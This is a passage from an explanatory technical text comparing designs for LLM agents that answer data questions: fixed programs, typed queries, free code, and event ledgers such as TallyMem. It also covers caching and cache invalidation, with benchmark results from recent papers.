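TS-Agent chooses each tool after seeing the previous result. An agent can instead write the whole sequence of actions first and execute it without looking at the observations, which *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) calls open-loop execution. This makes a run simpler but leaves little chance to correct a mistake during the run. A fixed plan would work for the manager's orders, because the agent needs a count and a mean whatever the filter returns. It would have failed for the solar panels, because the agent's first idea was wrong and the agent could discover this only by seeing the result.

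*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared agents that follow a fixed plan with agents that plan as they go in a loop, using 158 hard website tasks. Fixed plans gave more consistent results. The agents that planned as they went often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too early.

Many systems mix the two. The JPMorgan team contrasts its agent with the earlier TS-Reasoner, which it says relies on a one-shot plan. However, *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 47 papers, says that TS-Reasoner compiles a question into a pipeline of operators but can revise the plan and choose other operators based on feedback from running the pipeline. Hu and colleagues point to LATS, which adds a tree search to ReAct's loop so that the agent can explore several courses of action.

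*Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (Xie, Yuan and Wang, October 2026) introduces TSHarness, which separates measuring from answering. A "Perceiver" chooses tools and fills in a structured description of the series. Software copies the values from the tool records, so the model can't mistype them. An "Answerer", which is the same model in another role, interprets the description and can request more measurements. As in TS-Agent, fixed rules list the required types of evidence and the software reports which are missing, but in TSHarness the Answerer may answer without them. Another difference is that a separate call shows the model the raw series and asks for a first guess, which the Answerer then reconsiders.

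The agent loop raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 43.7% with direct reading to 62.6% on the benchmark used for development. Without the numerical tools, accuracy was 46.1%. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, gained less, rising from 66.8% to 72.1%. Qwen also improved on five other benchmarks. GPT-5.6-sol improved on four of them and lost about one point on the fifth, TimeOmni, or four questions out of 412.

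A plain ReAct loop with Qwen did worse than direct reading on four of the six benchmarks, so putting a model in a loop doesn't guarantee better answers. Showing the model measurements can also lower its accuracy. On the TSAQA benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol's first guesses from the raw series were right 61.2% of the time, but its final answers were right only 58.5% of the time after it considered the measurements.

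The loop back to the Perceiver contributed little to Qwen's results. On the development benchmark, Qwen's final answers were 18 points more accurate than its first guesses, but its Answerer never requested another measurement. The whole improvement came after measurements that the system had chosen before the Answerer began. GPT-5.6-sol requested more evidence on almost half of the TimeOmni questions, but its accuracy there barely changed.

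## Typed queries, fixed programs and free code

TS-Agent and TSHarness let the model pick from a set of tools and fill in the arguments. Developers can also give a model less freedom, or much more. For the manager's question, the shop could prepare a program called `large_order_summary` and have the model supply only the customer and the month. The finance team would already have decided whether an order for exactly £500 counts. Or the model could fill in a typed query, a form whose fields accept only certain kinds of value, such as a date, a column name or one of six operations. A model with the most freedom writes a Python script.

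| Design | What the model supplies | What it can express | What software can check before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | A type of question, plus values such as a month | Only questions that someone has prepared for | Whether an approved program exists and the values are valid |
| Typed query | Entries for scope, condition and operation | Any combination of the supported operations | Whether every entry is allowed and refers to something in the data |
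| Free code | A complete program | Almost any computation | Syntax and forbidden commands, but not in general what the program will do |

SQL falls between a typed query and free code. A database can reject any SQL that would change its contents, but a query that only reads can still be wrong. *GROUND* (2026), which adds business rules to model-written SQL, notes that a query with the wrong metric, join or filter can still run and return a plausible number.

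### Programs written in advance

The software company MasterControl tested the most restrictive design on manufacturing records. Its example question is "How many approved temperature-excursion deviations occurred last week?", and the answer is 17. Two systems could both return 17 after counting different things, because "last week" could mean a calendar week or the past seven days, and an incorrect join could count temperature readings instead of deviations.

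Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, therefore let the model interpret the question but not choose the method. The model turns the user's words into a request $c$ that uses only agreed terms. A fixed policy $\Pi$ then maps the request to a program:

$$\Pi(c) = (j, \theta) \ \text{ or clarify/reject}$$

Here $j$ identifies one of the approved programs and $\theta$ contains values such as a site or a date range. Engineers build and test the programs before anyone asks a question. The programs use eight kinds of operation, such as filtering records, relating tables, aggregating and ranking.

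The team proves that three of the eight operations (restrict, shape and relate) can express every first-order question about a finite database. These are questions built from "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all", such as "Which sites had no deviations?" Counting needs the separate aggregate operation. The proof covers what engineers could write with these operations, but a deployed system answers only the questions for which they have written a program. For any other question, it reports a gap in coverage.

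The experiment had 440 runs on eleven tasks with synthetic data. In 330 of them, one of three open models, each with about eight billion parameters, inspected the data and wrote SQL, using at most eight tool calls. In the other 110, software ran the approved program. Half the runs began with the user's question and half with a request already in the agreed terms. To pass, a procedure had to return the right value and the right supporting records, correctly labeled, on the original data and on four altered versions with complications such as ties and empty groups. The models' procedures passed in none of the 330 runs, and the approved programs passed in all 110.

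This result is less decisive than it looks. In 275 of the 330 runs, the model never produced a final procedure, which suggests that the task was too hard for models of this size. In five runs, a model found the right 17 records but labeled the evidence wrongly and returned no row when the group was empty. The approved programs could hardly fail when they received a ready-made request, because engineers had written them for exactly those tasks. A more informative result is that one of the small models, Qwen3-8B, interpreted the user's question correctly in all 55 runs that required it, although there were only eleven different questions. Bray and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or a bigger tool budget might do better. They also say the important number for a product is the share of real questions its programs cover, which they did not measure.

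The semantic layer from dbt, a data-software company, stores approved definitions of business metrics and generates SQL from them. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) reports that the layer scored 72.7% on an insurance dataset with few definitions, against 64.5% for SQL that a model wrote directly. The layer answered the questions its definitions covered and none of the others. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that with more complete definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% through the semantic layer and 90.0% with its own SQL. When they failed, the semantic layer usually refused to answer, while the model's SQL gave wrong numbers as if they were correct.

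Stored definitions can reveal some ambiguities before a query runs. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that treats "revenue" as ambiguous because the company has defined two revenue metrics, whether or not the model flags the word as ambiguous. This rule works only for terms that someone has defined, so it would not catch the ambiguous "their" in the manager's question.

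### Fixed programs for bank deposits

The model does slightly more in CIFQA, which answers questions about fixed deposits (savings that a customer leaves with a bank for an agreed term). Language-model agents classify the question, extract the amounts and dates, plan the calculation and write the reply. Python programs look up the interest rate, count the days, compute the interest and apply the rules on tax and early withdrawal.

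Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026) tested CIFQA on 126 questions, of which 101 needed a calculation. Answers had to be within one rupee of the correct amount. Using the open model Llama-Scout-17B, CIFQA got 95.54% of the calculations right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.66%, Gemini 3 scored 70.30% and GPT-5.3 scored 45.05%, although their prompts included the formulas and rate tables.

The team's results only partly support its conclusion that poor arithmetic is the main cause of errors and that a system's design matters more than the size of its model. Replacing Llama-Scout-17B with Llama-8B lowered accuracy by 27 points, to 68.81%. The Python programs were the same, so the difference must come from how the models interpreted the questions and planned the calculations. The programs also contributed more than arithmetic, because they adjusted for terms that cross a leap year, a banking convention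 that a calculator alone would not supply. When the researchers switched off that adjustment, CIFQA got only 12 of the 25 affected questions right.

The comparison with the larger models is hard to interpret. *CIFQA* describes them in one place as chat products with access to tools and in another as answering without outside computation, so it is unclear whether they could run code. The team also tuned its prompts on 21 questions and says it tested on the rest, but the published percentages match a total of 126 questions, which would include those 21.

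CIFQA did worse where its programs didn't fit the question. On questions about patterns in the rate table, such as how rates vary by term and type of customer, it scored 58.33%, against 83.33% for Gemini 3 and 75% for Claude. Looking up one exact rate helps little with a question about the whole table. On questions about the bank's written policies, it scored 72%, against 100% for Claude. Over all 126 questions, CIFQA led Claude by only four points.

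### Typed queries

A typed query can answer questions that nobody has prepared for, as long as they combine supported operations. Software can also check much of such a query before it runs, as Ai's system shows. In the insurance database, one table links people both to policies they hold and to policies they sold. SQL that omits the person's role still runs, but it mixes customers with sales agents. Ai's system gives the model a list of permitted routes through the data, with labels such as `Policy>PolicyAmount#4`. The model selects one, and software writes the joins and adds the role.

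Before running anything, the software checks that every label was on the list and that the plan includes everything it recognized in the question. It also prevents double counting. If a £540 order contains three items, joining orders to items produces three rows for that order, so a mean over the joined rows would include £540 three times. The software avoids this by totaling each measure separately before joining, and it rejects the plan if it has no supported way to do that.

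This system answered 37 of 38 insurance questions correctly in all three runs, while direct SQL did so for 21. In 114 runs, the system refused once and never returned a wrong answer, whereas direct SQL produced 29 clearly wrong answers. However, the system had business definitions that the SQL-writing model lacked, and Ai developed it while inspecting the benchmark. The result supports the system as a whole, and Ai does not claim that typed queries alone caused the gain.

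*SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) made a more even comparison, in which the same OpenAI model answered 1,200 questions in English and Portuguese about a synthetic company. Accuracy was low in every design and rose only slightly with structure, from 22.25% when the model wrote SQL to 22.58% when it called typed tools and 25.67% when it filled in one typed request. The typed request also cost 44% less per question than SQL. But 60.58% of its outcomes were unsafe or invalid, compared with 31.00% for SQL, though SQL led to far more wrongful refusals. Across the three designs, most recorded errors were requests that failed during execution or did not match the required format.

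Small models in particular may struggle with typed forms. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) had models search software code for patterns such as user input reaching a database. The larger Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 58.3% with a typed form, 43.3% when it wrote the search query directly and 25.0% as an agent making several tool calls. The form's advantage shrank to three to five points for two models with seven or eight billion parameters, because 35% to 47% of their attempts failed before producing a result. The form also limits which questions can be asked. Narasimhan's form covered all 20 test tasks, but a new kind of question would need new fields.

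### TallyMem: a typed query over an agent's history

In October 2026, researchers at Huawei released TallyMem, which runs typed queries over an agent's log. An agent that edits software or moves around a simulated home can leave a log of hundreds of steps, each with an action and an observation. Someone might later ask how often the agent opened a drawer or when it last changed a file.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, define the answer $y^\star$ to such a question $q$ in two parts:

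$$S^\star(q) = \{\, i \in I_q : \phi_q(a_i, o_i) = 1 \,\}, \qquad y^\star = g(S^\star(q))$$

The scope $I_q$ is the range of steps that the question covers. The predicate $\phi_q$ equals 1 when step $i$, with action $a_i$ and observation $o_i$, is the relevant kind of event. The operation $g$ counts, lists or groups the steps that qualify. The aggregation load is the size of $S^\star(q)$. For the manager's question, the scope would be the March orders, the predicate would be `amount > 500`, and the operations would be a count and a mean.

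TallyMem prepares an event ledger before anyone asks a question. The ledger has one row per step, and a program fills in the tool and the raw action. A language model adds the action's target, whether the action succeeded and what changed. For each outcome the model must quote supporting text, and software checks that the quote occurs in the observation. If it doesn't, the ledger keeps the row but lists the outcome as unknown. The check doesn't show that the model interpreted the quote correctly. Building the ledger takes 5.5 model calls and 42,000 tokens on average, but every later question about the same history can use it.

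For each question, the model writes up to four sub-queries, each with a scope, a predicate and an operation. Predicates match literal text in the ledger's columns. The operations are count, list, first, last, group and timeline. The language cannot compare amounts or calculate means, so TallyMem could not answer the manager's question.

An executor, which is ordinary software, checks each sub-query against the ledger. Every filter term must occur somewhere in the right column, and at least one row must satisfy the whole query. If a sub-query fails either test, the executor discards it and keeps the others. If the log lists an appliance as "fridge" and the query uses "refrigerator", the count would be zero however often the agent had opened it. TallyMem therefore treats an empty match as a possible fault in the query, never as a verified zero. When a list or timeline comes back empty, the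 executor retries once with only the object and action filters and marks any result as relaxed.

The drawback is that TallyMem can't confirm a true zero, so the model must work it out from the log. This seems to have done little harm in the team's controlled test, where the system correctly answered at least 10 of the 11 questions that had no matching events.

Each retained result includes the operation, the filters, the number of matching steps, the computed values and the step numbers behind them. The model receives these results together with excerpts from the original log. Trajectory Memory (TM), a component that stores the log word for word, selects up to 26,000 tokens of excerpts for each question. TM without the ledger and queries is the main baseline in the experiments.

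### Counting 150 actions

One test history has 150 steps, numbered from 0, in a simulated home. The question is what types of actions the agent performed up to step 149 and how often. TallyMem's model wrote a single sub-query with the scope 0 to 149, a predicate that matches every step and an operation that groups the steps by tool.

| Action | Correct and TallyMem | Reading the full log | Reading TM's excerpts |
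|---|---|---|---|
| go | 77 | 70 | 69 |
| look | 49 | 47 | 40 |
| open | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| close | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| examine | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| help | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| take | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 139 | 140 |

Qwen3-32B wrote all three answers. When it read the full log, it got five of the eight counts wrong, and its total shows that it missed at least 11 steps. When it read TM's excerpts, which left out the first 18 steps, its counts added up to 140, although it could see only 132 steps. With TallyMem, it only had to copy the eight counts from the executor's result, which also gave the step numbers for each action, so readers can check the count of seven openings by looking up those steps.

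### Gains at high load

For a controlled test, the Huawei team generated 645 questions about 66 histories and extracted the correct answers from the raw logs, without using the ledger or a model. Accuracy was 82.8% with TM and 93.8% with TallyMem.

Some of that gain depends on wording. TM includes a simple counter that runs when a question contains certain phrases. In simulated homes, TM correctly answered all the questions that asked "how many times", but only 46.7% of them when they were reworded to ask "how often". In software histories, the same change reduced its accuracy on counts over the full log from 97.2% to 8.3%. The change barely affected TallyMem. A fixed program that always counted steps by tool scored 89.9%, so a model-written query was not needed for much of the benefit. The fixed program fell behind mainly on software histories, where a question may depend on a file path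 or a command within a tool.

A harder test used MINTEval, a benchmark that includes questions about the change histories of software projects. The team adapted the ledger and the query instructions on 25 projects, then ran the system once on 776 questions from 99 others. TallyMem scored 49.0%, TM 35.2% and reading the history directly 39.2%. The gain over TM was largest on questions about the order of changes to files, where the score rose from 17.6% to 43.1%. Scores did not improve on questions that required several linked facts. On counting questions, direct reading scored 52.5% and TallyMem 47.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models had a context limit of 40,960 tokens, which cut off long histories, and current models would lose less of them.

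On the full AMA-Bench, a set of 2,496 questions about agent histories, the improvement was much smaller, from 69.8% with TM to 71.1%. Even this gain depended on a router, a rule that shows the computed result to the model only when the query matches more than 15 steps. Without the router, accuracy was 70.4%, and the difference from TM was not significant. All the net gain came from 212 questions above the threshold, where accuracy rose from 43.9% to 59.4%.

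The effect of load is clearest in a diagnostic set that Yang and colleagues selected for questions about counts, changes and lists of actions. The table gives accuracy for two open models, which were shown the computed result whenever there was one.

| Steps matched by the query | Questions | Qwen3-32B, TM | Qwen3-32B, TallyMem | gpt-oss-120b, TM | gpt-oss-120b, TallyMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
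| 1–15 | 299 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| 16–100 | 102 | 44.1% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| Over 100 | 37 | 2.7% | 48.6% | 10.8% | 62.2% |

At low load, the model can usually find the answer in the log itself, and a badly specified query can mislead it. In one group of low-load questions, adding the computed result lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by five points. The load figures come from TallyMem's own queries, so a wrong query can put a question in the wrong row. The highest row has only 37 questions, but the gap there is far too large to be due to chance.

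Simply telling gpt-oss-120b to list every relevant step before answering raised its accuracy on the diagnostic set from 68.9% to 74.0%, slightly above TallyMem's 73.0%. Above 100 steps, however, its accuracy with this instruction was only 18.9%. Combining the instruction with TallyMem worked best, with 76.3% accuracy overall and 67.6% above 100 steps.

### TallyMem's errors

Qwen3-32B with TallyMem answered 214 of the 630 diagnostic questions incorrectly. In 66 of these cases, it had received no computed result. One annotator classified the other 148 using a procedure the team had fixed in advance. In 42 of those, the model's answer agreed with the log, and the fault was in the benchmark's answer or the automatic judge. Two were unclear.

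The remaining 104 errors were the system's, but none came from the executor. Specification errors accounted for 51, wrong ledger entries for 21, the model's misuse of a correct result for 21, and parts of a question that the computation did not cover for 11.

In most specification errors, the query selected the wrong events. A filter for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10", because the query looks for text anywhere in the field. For a question about which containers the agent had interacted with, the benchmark counted only opening and closing, while the query included every step that named a container. In 26 of the 51 cases, the query's interpretation was reasonable but differed from the benchmark's. Generating five queries and keeping the results that at least three of them returned did not help, because the model tended to make the same choice each time.

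In the controlled test, accuracy reached 99.2% on questions about events that the ledger records when the team replaced the model's queries with correct ones. In one group of questions about edits to a file, 21 of the model's 36 queries also counted views of the file, and correct queries raised accuracy from 75.0% to 97.2%. Correct queries didn't help with questions about commands that ended with an error code, where accuracy stayed at 22.2% because the ledger has no column for the code.

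Comparing only the final count with the right answer can hide such errors. If $S$ is the set of steps that the query selected, then

$$|S| - |S^\star| = |S \setminus S^\star| - |S^\star \setminus S|$$

The error in the count is the number of extra steps minus the number of missed steps, so a query that includes one failed attempt and misses one successful attempt still returns the right number. The attached step numbers let a person see which events the query counted.

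### Free code and its security cost

Code can compare amounts, calculate means, join tables and repeat a step until a condition holds, none of which TallyMem's query language can do. It can also keep data out of the context window. In an example from Anthropic, a script fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filters it for pending orders, and prints how many there are and the first five for the model to review.

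Letting a model write its own code does not necessarily make its answers more accurate. The Huawei team had Qwen3-32B write Python over the same ledger, with access to the raw log as well. The programs scored 86.2% on the controlled test, below TallyMem's 93.8%, and 62.1% on the diagnostic questions, about the same as TM alone. The questions about error codes should have favored Python, because the codes appear in the raw log, but none of the 36 programs searched it. They used short quotes in the ledger or counted steps marked as failures, and they scored 19.4%. This test used one open model with one prompt, and models that are better at programming may write better programs.

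One problem with general-purpose code is that it allows many ways to write the same thing. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) introduces a small language for data processing in which each operation has one form and every intermediate result needs a name. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, learned the language from the prompt alone and got 95.8% of the tasks right, against 91.2% in Python. The difference was greatest on ten tasks with several steps, where the model scored 100% in Anka and 60% in Python. Many of the failed Python programs reused a variable name and overwrote an earlier result. On ten tasks with complicated conditions, the model scored 90% in Anka and 100% in Python.

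Free code also creates security risks, because model-written code can do anything that the program running it has permission to do. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) warns that such code could accidentally overwrite files, use up memory or leak private data. Attackers can also exploit it, because text in the prompt can influence what the model writes. A 2025 security notice, CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code*, concerns a data-analysis library that treated any code its model generated as trusted.

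The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts files, network access, memory and running time. The Huawei team ran its Python programs in one, with no network access and a ten-second limit. Anthropic notes that sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring add work that direct tool calls avoid. TallyMem's executor runs only its own fixed operations, so its queries can't delete files and don't need a sandbox. Misleading text in a log could still lead to a wrong query.

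A system from researchers at American Express takes the restriction almost to its limit, allowing only equations made of numbers, parentheses and the four basic arithmetic operators. A model first works out an answer in text. The calculator agent, which is the same model with another prompt, extracts the equations, and Python evaluates them. The model then writes a final answer using the corrected results.

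*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (Tan, Seng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with plain reasoning and with full Python programs on 717 questions from TATQA and 883 from FinQA, two sets drawn from financial reports. It does not name the two models used.

| Model and questions | Reasoning in text | Python program | Calculator agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, TATQA | 72.8% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
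| Weaker model, FinQA | 63.8% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Stronger model, TATQA | 84.4% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Stronger model, FinQA | 74.0% | 71.6% | 75.0% |

The calculator agent beat Python programs in three of the four comparisons, by at most about three points. Adding a critic before the calculator lowered the weaker model's average from 77.7% to 73.7%, because the critic changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it corrected wrong ones. For short calculations on a few figures from a report, Tan and colleagues got most of the benefit of code without running a model-written program. The calculator would help little with a year of orders, because the model would still have to find every amount and copy it correctly into the equation.

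## Storing evidence and intermediate results for reuse

The evidence cache in the orders example, TS-Agent's evidence log and TallyMem's ledger all store information that later steps or questions can reuse. Any such store needs a key, which the software looks up to find earlier work. If the lookup finds a stored result, it is a hit and the agent can skip the work; otherwise it is a miss. A hit helps only if redoing the work would still produce the stored result.

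| What the system stores | Typical key | What a hit saves | How it can lead to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Source and filter, such as customer C17 and March | Fetching the records | Someone has changed the source since |
| Tool output | Tool name and arguments | Running the tool | The result also depends on something outside the arguments |
| Facts extracted from text | The text and the fields to extract | Reading the text again | The model misread the text, or the new question needs a field it left out |
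| Derived statistics | The operation and its inputs | Recalculating | An input has changed |
| Whole answers | The wording of the question | The entire run | A similar question needs different data |
| The model's processing of a prompt prefix | The exact text from the start of the prompt | Processing that text | The records in the prompt are out of date |

Caching prompt prefixes matters most to developers who let the model read the data directly. A model must process its whole prompt before it writes anything, and a provider can keep the numerical results for the next request. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the key is a hash (a short fingerprint) of everything up to a marked point. An entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use restarts that period. Storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs a tenth of that normal price. Sending the same list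 of orders with two questions therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of two times.

The model still has to find and count the orders itself for each question. Corrections are also awkward because the cached prefix must match exactly, and Anthropic notes that a change anywhere in it means recomputing everything after the change. An application can preserve the cache hit by adding the correction at the end of the prompt, but the prompt then contains both the old and new amounts, and the model has to use the right one.

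### Leaving the data outside the context

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the data out of the model's context by storing the entire prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and first few characters, and writes code to search or split it. Python keeps the intermediate results in other variables. After each step, the model receives a shortened version of whatever the code printed. The code can also call another language model, for instance once for every line of a document. When the code sets a variable called `Final`, the software returns its value as the answer.

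Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 Oolong questions with about 131,000 tokens of text, and on Oolong-Pairs, a set of 20 harder questions about pairs of items. The table gives scores and average costs per question for GPT-5.

| Method | Oolong | Cost | Oolong-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Text in a variable, no calls to other models | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
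| Text in a variable, code can call GPT-5-mini | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| As above, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Moving the text into a variable lowered the Oolong score by eight points when the code could not call another model. Python can count labels exactly, but without a model to assign them, the code had to rely on keywords. When the code can call a model, the count is still exact, but each label is a model's judgment, as in Binder's programs. The 12-point gain over direct reading amounts to about six of the 50 questions.

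The advantage is clearest when the text is too long to read. On search questions over 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, the system with one level of calls scored 91.3%. But the coding agent OpenCode scored 94.0% with the documents in a file, so any method that keeps documents outside the context may be enough. Adding levels of calls can lower scores. The score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on Oolong when Zhang and colleagues added a second level, because the model often made syntax errors and the extra calls multiplied them.

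Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a similar arrangement for tool results. Claude writes a Python script that runs in an isolated container. When the script calls a tool, it pauses while the application runs the tool, and the result goes to the script instead of the model. In Anthropic's example, a manager wants to know who in a team of 20 exceeded their travel budget. The script processes more than 2,000 expense items, and the model receives only the two or three names.

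In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that need only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. A script saves little if the model has to look at each result before deciding what to do next.

An application can send the container's ID with a later request to reuse its stored state for up to 30 days. This reduces the work needed to answer follow-up questions, but a list of orders saved three weeks ago will not include later corrections.

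Recursive Language Models normally start each question from scratch, even when the documents are the same. *PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small page of notes to the prompt. The notes describe what the documents contain and how they are organized, and can include results from earlier questions. After each run, a model proposes new notes and marks old ones as helpful, harmful, neutral or stale. When the notes exceed a fixed length, software removes the least valuable ones.

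On the same part of Oolong, the notes raised GPT-5-mini's score from 30.3 to 58.1, while keeping the whole earlier conversation raised it only to 32.0. But by default, the model that writes the notes has no correct answers to check the notes against, so a wrong total could enter them and cause errors in later runs.

### Facts extracted from text

If the orders were scattered through long email threads, a model would have to extract the amounts before a program could filter them. *IE as Cache* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent build a table of extracted information as it works (IE stands for information extraction). A model first uses the question to decide which fields it needs, such as order number, date and amount, then reads the text and fills in those fields. The agent then works from the table, and the full text stays outside its context.

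When something is missing, the agent calls `seek_information` with a description of what it needs, for example which orders the customer later cancelled. A model extracts that information from the full text. Another call merges it into the table, removes duplicates and drops details that seem unimportant.

The main test used TACT, whose questions require combining facts from different parts of a text. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers.

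| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly from the text | 42.74 | 25.81 |
| ReAct | 57.26 | 57.26 |
| Extracts a table once, then queries it with code | 61.29 | 26.29 |
| IE-as-Cache without updates | 65.32 | 62.90 |
| IE-as-Cache | 71.77 | 62.90 |

The updates improved GPT-4o's score by about six points but did not improve Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with a test of 124 questions, which would mean the updates helped it answer eight more correctly. Giving GPT-4o the benchmark's own choice of fields raised its score only to 73.39, which suggests that choosing the fields was not the main difficulty. On a calendar-scheduling task, GPT-4o scored 65.2% with IE-as-Cache and 57.0% with ReAct, but Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with ordinary chain-of-thought.

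Lv and colleagues measured accuracy but not time or token use. Each request for more information makes a model read the full text again, so the method may not save time or tokens over reading the text directly. The agent can reuse a table only across the steps of a single question, because each question gets a new choice of fields and a new table. Apart from answering, the agent can only ask for more facts, so it does any arithmetic in its own text.

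### When a record changes

Suppose the shop discovers that the order for £610 was really for £460. Every entry in the agent's cache depends on that order, directly or through another entry.

| Stored entry | Old value | Correct value | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `march_orders` | 120, 540, 610, 75, 980, 500 | 120, 540, 460, 75, 980, 500 | It contains the corrected order |
| `large_orders` | 540, 610, 980 | 540, 980 | 460 does not pass the filter |
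| `large_count` | 3 | 2 | `large_orders` has lost an order |
| `large_mean` | 710 | 760 | 1,520 divided by 2 |

Invalidation means removing or marking entries that may no longer be right. If the cache records which entries each result came from, software can start at `march_orders` and follow the links to the other three. The cache might also hold the total number of March orders, 6, and the largest, 980, which depend on `march_orders` too but are still correct. Software that only follows links would recalculate them anyway, which is safe but adds a little unnecessary work.

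Missing an entry is worse. If the software refreshed the count but not the mean, the agent would report two orders with a mean of £710, a combination that was never true. The manager would probably not notice, especially as the correct mean goes up when the order's amount goes down.

Software can sometimes update a result without rereading all the records. The old total was 2,130 for three orders. Removing the 610 order leaves 1,520 for two orders, so the new mean is 760. This works for counts, totals and means, but not always for a maximum. If the corrected order had been the largest, the software would have to look through the others again.

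### Expiry times and invalidation rules

Many caches store only a tool's name, arguments and output, so they can't follow such links. The simplest protection is to delete each entry after a fixed time. *ToolCaching* (2026) points out that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks while a share price or sensor reading may be out of date in seconds, so a single time limit for all tools is either wasteful or unsafe. With a one-hour limit, the manager could still get the old mean of £710 almost an hour after the correction.

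An agent's own actions can also change what a tool returns. For example, the same call to read a file gives different results before and after the agent edits it. *TVCACHE* (2026) therefore reuses a result only if the tool's environment is in the same state as before. It tracks that state through the sequence of earlier calls. The system is for training, where many copies of an agent attempt the same task and often begin with the same steps.

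*Tool Cache Agent* has a language model write the caching rules. The model reads the tool descriptions and sorts the tools into those that read data and those that change it. For each reading tool, it decides whether to keep results permanently, for a limited time or not at all. For each tool that changes data, it lists the stored results to delete. For example, a call to `delete_order` deletes the stored `get_order` result for the same order number.

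On 582 tool calls from a retail customer-service benchmark, caching returned 35 wrong results without these deletion rules and six with them. The remaining six came from hidden dependencies, such as a tool that changes the items in an order and also updates the customer's record. Its arguments don't include the customer's ID, so they can't be used to find which customer record to delete from the cache. The same problem arises with the manager's question, because a call that corrects an order by its number doesn't include customer C17 or March in its arguments. A rule that only matches arguments would therefore leave the old `march_orders` in place.

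The time such a cache saves depends on how often the agent repeats a call. The table shows the results for a ReAct agent with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Benchmark | Average uses of each search query | Hit rate | Time without cache | Time with cache | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.11 | 6.8% | 6.13 s | 5.93 s | 1.03× |
| Movie recommendations | 13.55 | 60.8% | 21.31 s | 13.15 s | 1.62× |
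| ParallelQA | 7.19 | 43.1% | 25.35 s | 15.01 s | 1.69× |

The cache did not change accuracy. For LLMCompiler, an agent that already runs tool calls in parallel, the speed-up was at most 1.20×. On the retail benchmark, caching increased the average call time from 6.7 to 714 milliseconds, because the tools only read small local files, which was much faster than looking up a stored result. Speed alone is therefore no reason for an agent to cache a calculation as small as the mean of six numbers.

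### Keeping derived facts current

When a cached result becomes invalid, the agent normally has to recompute it. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (Pinheiro, 2026) tests a way to avoid most of that work. The agent writes rules in Datalog, a logic language, and an engine works out every fact that follows from them. The agent could write one rule that a parent is an ancestor and another that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. The engine keeps the resulting list of ancestors, so if the next question is which of someone's ancestors are women, the agent needs only one more rule.

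When the data changes, the engine treats a new fact as +1 and a removed fact as −1, and uses the rules to update only the results affected by the change. Correcting the order would mean removing the fact with 610 and adding one with 460. However, the session uses a basic form of Datalog that has no operations for counts or means, so it could not keep the manager's £760 up to date.

Pinheiro compared this session with SQL and Python sessions that could also store results. The questions came in three series about generated data on universities, a social network and a family tree. For 12 of the 16 questions, the agents could reuse something from an earlier question, and their prompts included a note that such reuse would often be useful. The times in the table are medians for a series of seven questions on a version of the university data with 13.4 million facts.

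| Model and measure | Datalog | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reused earlier work | 144 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 2 of 144 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, time for seven questions | 31.2 s | 48.2 s | 56.3 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reused earlier work | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, time for seven questions | 46.0 s | 45.2 s | 96.8 s |

Haiku benefited from Datalog because the session kept its earlier work automatically. It was 17 seconds faster with Datalog than with SQL, and almost half of that difference came from writing less code. Opus stored useful tables in SQL without being required to, so Datalog was no faster for it than SQL while the data stayed fixed.

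Datalog had no advantage in accuracy either. Both models answered every question in the series correctly in all three languages. On separate questions for which the engine had already derived the standard facts, Haiku got 66 of 69 right in Datalog, 69 in SQL and 68 in Python. When it answered without reasoning first, it got 62 right in Datalog and all 69 in both SQL and Python. Neither set of differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the second may mean that models need more reasoning to use a less familiar language.

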